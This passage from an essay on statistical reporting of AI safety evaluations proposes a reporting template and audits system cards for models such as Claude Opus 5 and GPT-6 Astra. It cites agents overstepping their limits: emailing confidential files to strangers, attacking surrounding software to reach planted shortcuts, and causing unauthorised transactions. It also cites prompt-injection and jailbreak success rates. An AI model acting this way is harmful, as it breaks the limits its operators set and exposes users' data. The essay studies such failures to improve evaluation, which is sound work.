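| Any-violation rate | 7.5% (3 of 40) | None by name, but the reader knows there are three | How widespread are violations within 25 rollouts? |
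| Worst-family rate | 36% (9 of 25) | A | How often does the weakest family fail? |
| Violations per seed | 2, 3, 1, 5, 1 | All three, if each row names its families | How much does one pass differ from the next? |
| Full matrix | 1,000 cells | All three | All of the above |

An evaluator needs worst-case metrics to locate a failure, clustered intervals to show how uncertain the mean is, and per-seed counts to show how repeatable a failure is. For example, if family A's nine violations had come from only two passes, five in one and four in the other, the pooled rate, its clustered interval and the worst-family rate would not change. Only the per-seed counts would suggest that something went wrong during those passes.

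If the evaluator had instead tested another 360 families and found no violations in them, the worst-family rate and the violations per seed wouldn't change, but the upper end of the clustered interval would fall from 3.0% to 0.3%. If family A's nine violations had come from nine different families on the same seeds, the per-seed counts would stay the same, but the worst-family rate would fall from 36% to 8%.

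### A one-page template

The template below puts these results on one page. The example adds a few invented details about the system, the grading and the severity of the violations.

| Field | Filled-in example |
|---|---|
| Claim, written before the run | No family has a boundary violation in its 25 rollouts. Result: false for three families. |
| System | Office agent, version 2.1, all safeguards on |
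| Units and counts | 40 families × 5 items × 5 seeds = 1,000 rollouts. A family is all items from one source prompt. |
| Exclusions | 1,000 planned, 1,000 scored. No reruns in the main results. No prompts deleted as near-copies. |
| Grading | A model graded every rollout. A person read all 12 violations and 100 rollouts graded safe. |
| Pooled rate | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%). 95% interval 0.3% to 4.6% (Wilson, clustered by family, effective sample size 144). |
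| Any-violation rate | 3 of 40 families (7.5%) at 25 rollouts per family. Exact 95% interval 1.6% to 20.4%. |
| Worst families | A: 9 of 25 (36%). B: 2 of 25 (8%). C: 1 of 25 (4%). Separate rerun of A with new seeds: 7 of 25 (28%). |
| Violations per seed | 2, 3, 1, 5, 1. A failed on every seed, B on seeds 2 and 4, C on seed 4. |
| Severe violations | Eight (A1 five times, B1 twice, C1 once). The agent emailed a confidential attachment to a stranger, which nobody can undo. |
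| Other violations | Four (A2 three times, A3 once). The agent shared a link to the file, which its owner could revoke. |

The registered claim comes first so that the evaluator can't lead with whichever rate looks best. The severe violations need written descriptions because none of the rates shows that two-thirds of the violations were irreversible.

Kaur offers a longer template, with 22 fields, for tests that found no violations. Both templates include the unit, the counts and the number of runs per prompt. Kaur also asks for the intra-cluster correlation and two upper bounds, an exact one that ignores clustering and one from a model that allows for it. Most of the other fields help readers judge how much the result should change their minds, such as how often the same procedure elicits harm from a model known to be dangerous. Kaur has no fields for exclusions, individual families, seeds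 or severity. Some of these would be empty after a test with no violations, but exclusions matter more then, because a single excluded run could have been the only violation.

Kaur's "claim licensed" field is worth borrowing because it gives the reader the strongest conclusion the design supports. With the family as the unit, the invented evaluation would have 40 trials. Halving the odds of a 1% violation rate takes 138, so even if the evaluation had found no violations, the evaluator could claim only an upper bound of 7.2%.

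Laboratories seem unlikely to hold all the data the template requires, although Kaur writes that they already do. One field is for the procedure's success rate against an acceptable model, which Kaur says in the limitations is harder to estimate than its success rate against a dangerous one. Another is for how far the test prompts are from each kind of real use, including attacks, and Kaur found no large public collection of attacks.

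*Evaluation Cards* covers AI benchmarks in general. It arranges every score in five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. Its "family" is a group of related benchmarks, such as the versions of SWE-bench. A family of test items is closest to a split, such as the algebra problems in a mathematics test, so an evaluator could use splits to record each item family's result separately.

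The scheme mainly covers whether someone else could interpret and repeat a result. Its analysis of about 102,000 published results found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. The "System" row of the template should link to a full list of settings. This doesn't fix the statistical gaps, because a report could give every setting and still print only a pooled rate.

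### Evaluation software

Much of the data for the template already exists when a run ends. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, logs each run's prompts, outputs, scores and configuration, according to the comparison of tools in *Evaluation Cards*. Every Eval Ever, a community repository, accepts results for individual items and has converters for Inspect and two other common programs. An evaluator who uses one of these programs can therefore publish the matrix with little extra work if each item has its family label.

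Software can also be designed not to calculate an average. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that grades the actions language models recommend to operators of industrial plants. It checks each recommendation at five levels, including whether the evidence is valid, whether the system has the authority to act, and what a simulation predicts will happen. A recommendation that fails at any level gets no total score, so a correct diagnosis can't make up for a forbidden action.

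This rule protects against averaging within one recommendation but not across many. An evaluator could still publish the share of recommendations that passed and leave out which plant faults the failures involved. The program also doesn't record the seeds used to generate the recommendations, so the evaluator has to log those separately.

### The review of nine disclosures

Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models, from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report to Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Only one result in them gave both the exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the documents gave the information about clustering that a reader would need to interpret the rate.

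The one result is presumably the Claude 2 test's four of 328 prompts, where the unit was ambiguous. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the full audit to later work, so readers can't yet check which results it counted. The review covers an earlier period, but many results in the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 are still given only as percentages.

### Checks for readers

A reader can often learn more from a percentage than the developer printed. These checks need only a calculator:

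1. Find the number of families, items and runs, and multiply them to get the planned total.
2. See whether the printed rate matches a whole number of runs out of that total. If it doesn't, some runs may be missing or the developer may have averaged in another way.
3. Work out how few and how many items could contain the failures.
4. Recalculate the margin of error, first as if all runs were independent and then as if all runs of an item were identical.
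5. For a rate of zero, find the number of independent trials and calculate the upper bound.
6. Look for medians, averages over several settings, and changes reported without the underlying rates.
7. Before comparing two reports, find a model that both tested and see whether it got the same score.

For the third check, suppose a developer ran *J* items *m* times each and *v* runs failed. Then

$$\left\lceil \frac{v}{m}\right\rceil\;\le\;\text{items with a failure}\;\le\;\min(v,J),$$

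where the brackets mean rounding up.

### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic tested whether Opus 5, running as a Claude Code agent, would help with malicious coding, such as writing malware. The test had 61 malicious prompts and 61 that the model should help with, each run ten times. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious requests and succeeded on 99.82% of the permitted ones.

Neither rate matches a whole number of runs out of 610. For the malicious prompts, 542 refusals would give 88.85% and 543 would give 89.02%. The card compares four models on both sets of prompts, and none of the other six rates does either. If Anthropic scored every run as a yes or a no, at least one run must be missing from each of the eight results.

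Readers can't determine how many runs are missing. If 99.82% is a share of all scored runs, there was one failure in 541 to 571 runs, so 39 to 69 of the planned 610 are missing. But Anthropic may have calculated a rate for each prompt and then averaged the 61 rates. In that case, one failure in nine scored runs of a single prompt would also give 99.82%, with only one run missing. Readers could tell which explanation is right if Anthropic had published the number of scored runs.

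The distribution of failures across prompts is just as unclear. If nearly all the malicious runs were scored, about 67 were not refusals. The model could have complied almost every time with just seven prompts, or at least once with each of the 61 prompts. These cases need different fixes, and the second would suggest that an attacker only needs to ask repeatedly. Anthropic's prompt injection tables include the number of scenarios with at least one success, and adding the same column here would remove most of the doubt.

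Anthropic gives no margin of error for this test. The 95% margin for the malicious prompts would be about ±2.5 points if the ten runs of a prompt were independent, and about ±7.9 points if they always agreed. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests, but readers can't tell from the printed rates whether its 3.4-point lead would persist on other prompts.

The refusal rates for the card's 112 malicious computer-use tasks are easier to reconstruct. If each task ran once with thinking and once without, Opus 5's rate of 93.75% is 210 refusals out of 224 runs. The 14 runs without a refusal would have come from between seven and 14 tasks. The rates for three of the other four models also match whole numbers of refusals out of 224. Sonnet 5's 84.68% does not, but it matches 188 out of 222, so two of its runs may be missing.

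Anthropic does report margins of error for its test of election-related misuse. It ran each of the 12 scenarios ten times, with different simulated users and conversation lengths. On Claude.ai, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of conversations (± 5%). All nine margins in the table match the formula for independent conversations, with 120 conversations for a single thinking setting and 240 for results that combine two.

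That margin is reasonable for these 12 scenarios but probably too narrow for election misuse in general. If conversations within a scenario had a correlation of 0.25, as in the invented evaluation, the ± 5% would widen to about ± 9%, and even that would be based on only 12 scenarios.

The sixth check applies to the influence campaign test. At the highest difficulty, the version of Opus 5 without safeguards had a median score of 23.5 out of 32 over eight attempts at voter suppression, so its best attempt could have scored anywhere from 23.5 to 32.

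### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has some of the template's features. One table of jailbreak results includes 95% confidence intervals. In another test, an attacker adapts over several turns, and Astra succeeds only if it resists every attempt within a stated budget. This is the same idea as pass^k, and OpenAI plots the result for different budgets.

Other results are reported as rates without counts. In simulated workplaces, Astra caused an unintended harmful outcome in 3.4% of cases when it had no policy telling it when to ask for approval. The rate was 6.8% for unauthorised transactions and 0.0% for four other kinds of harm, including service disruption. The overall rate is lower than the rate for transactions, so each kind of harm must have its own denominator, and OpenAI doesn't report any of them.

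The zeros are therefore hard to interpret. When Astra did have the approval policy, its rate of service disruption was 0.3%. If that was a single case, the test had 286 to 400 runs for this kind of harm. With the same number of runs, the earlier 0.0% would have an upper bound of 0.7% to 1.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.8% under the same conditions, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance. If the 0.3% came from several cases in a larger test, the evidence for an improvement would be stronger.

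OpenAI reports another zero from a test with planted shortcuts that an agent could reach only by attacking the surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack 55.4% of the time at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary, because the test had only two planted services. If those two were a random sample, the upper bound on the share of such services Astra would attack would be 78%. OpenAI expanded its warnings about zero observed failures six days after publishing the card.

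Relative changes are harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as GPT-5.6 Sol for higher-severity misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The system card puts the reduction at about 53% on a matched set of tasks and describes the behaviour as very rare. A 53% reduction could be a fall from 15 flags to seven or from 1,500 to 705. If the models were equally safe, a difference at least as large as the first would occur by chance about 13% of the time, but chance could not plausibly explain the second. Printing the two counts would distinguish these cases and take less space than the percentage and its explanation.

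The seventh check rules out comparing Astra with Opus 5 on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra in OpenAI's card and 2.0% for Opus 5 in Anthropic's. But the cards used different versions of the benchmark. OpenAI's version had 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition, and Anthropic's had 1,130 from one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both cards, had a rate of 27.0% in OpenAI's and 20.0% in Anthropic's. We therefore can't tell from the two cards whether Opus 5 is safer than Astra, or by how much.

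### Gemini

Google's model cards give readers the least data to check. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the results of automated safety tests as percentage changes from an earlier model. The AI Agent Index, a database of deployed AI agents, notes that Google reported fewer violations in usage-policy tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro than in the previous generation, but likewise gave no absolute numbers.

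A reader can't apply the first five checks to a result reported only as a change, because a fall of two percentage points could be from 3% to 1% or from 42% to 40%. These examples describe Google DeepMind's earlier practice, since its *Model cards* page lists later cards, including one for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026.

### Costs of fuller reporting

The Opus 5 card is already more than 190 pages long, and a full page for each safety test would make it much longer. *Evaluation Cards* argues that forms and checklists are very burdensome, duplicate work and have rarely been widely adopted. Developers could reserve the full template for tests of irreversible harms and give each other test a single row with the counts, the any-violation rate and the worst family. The matrix belongs in a data file so that it doesn't lengthen the card.

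Naming the worst family can also help attackers. If a report states that an agent leaks attachments in 36% of rollouts when a request has a certain form, attackers learn what to try. Developers can also train on published prompts, which makes the test easier without necessarily making the model safer. A coded entry such as "Family 17: 9 of 25" shows how concentrated the failures are without revealing how to cause them. The developer can give the family descriptions to an independent evaluator immediately and publish them after fixing the failures. Until then, the public has to trust the evaluator, which is better than having to trust the developer alone.

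More results also create more chances to be misled. If an evaluator compares two equally safe models on 40 families at the usual 5% threshold, about two comparisons will look significant by chance. A journalist or a competitor could quote only those two. In the Astra results, the approval policy lowered the overall rate of harmful outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0%, but the rate for data exfiltration rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. Someone could present that rise as evidence that the policy increases exfiltration, although it may well be noise. A registered primary claim gives readers a reason to discount such findings.

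Being more open than its competitors also puts a developer at a disadvantage. If Anthropic had published only the 0.54% average for the desktop attacks on Opus 5, without the scenario count, the same results would have made the model look safer. As long as disclosure is voluntary, buyers and journalists can reduce this disadvantage by treating a missing count as a reason for doubt instead of assuming there was nothing to report.
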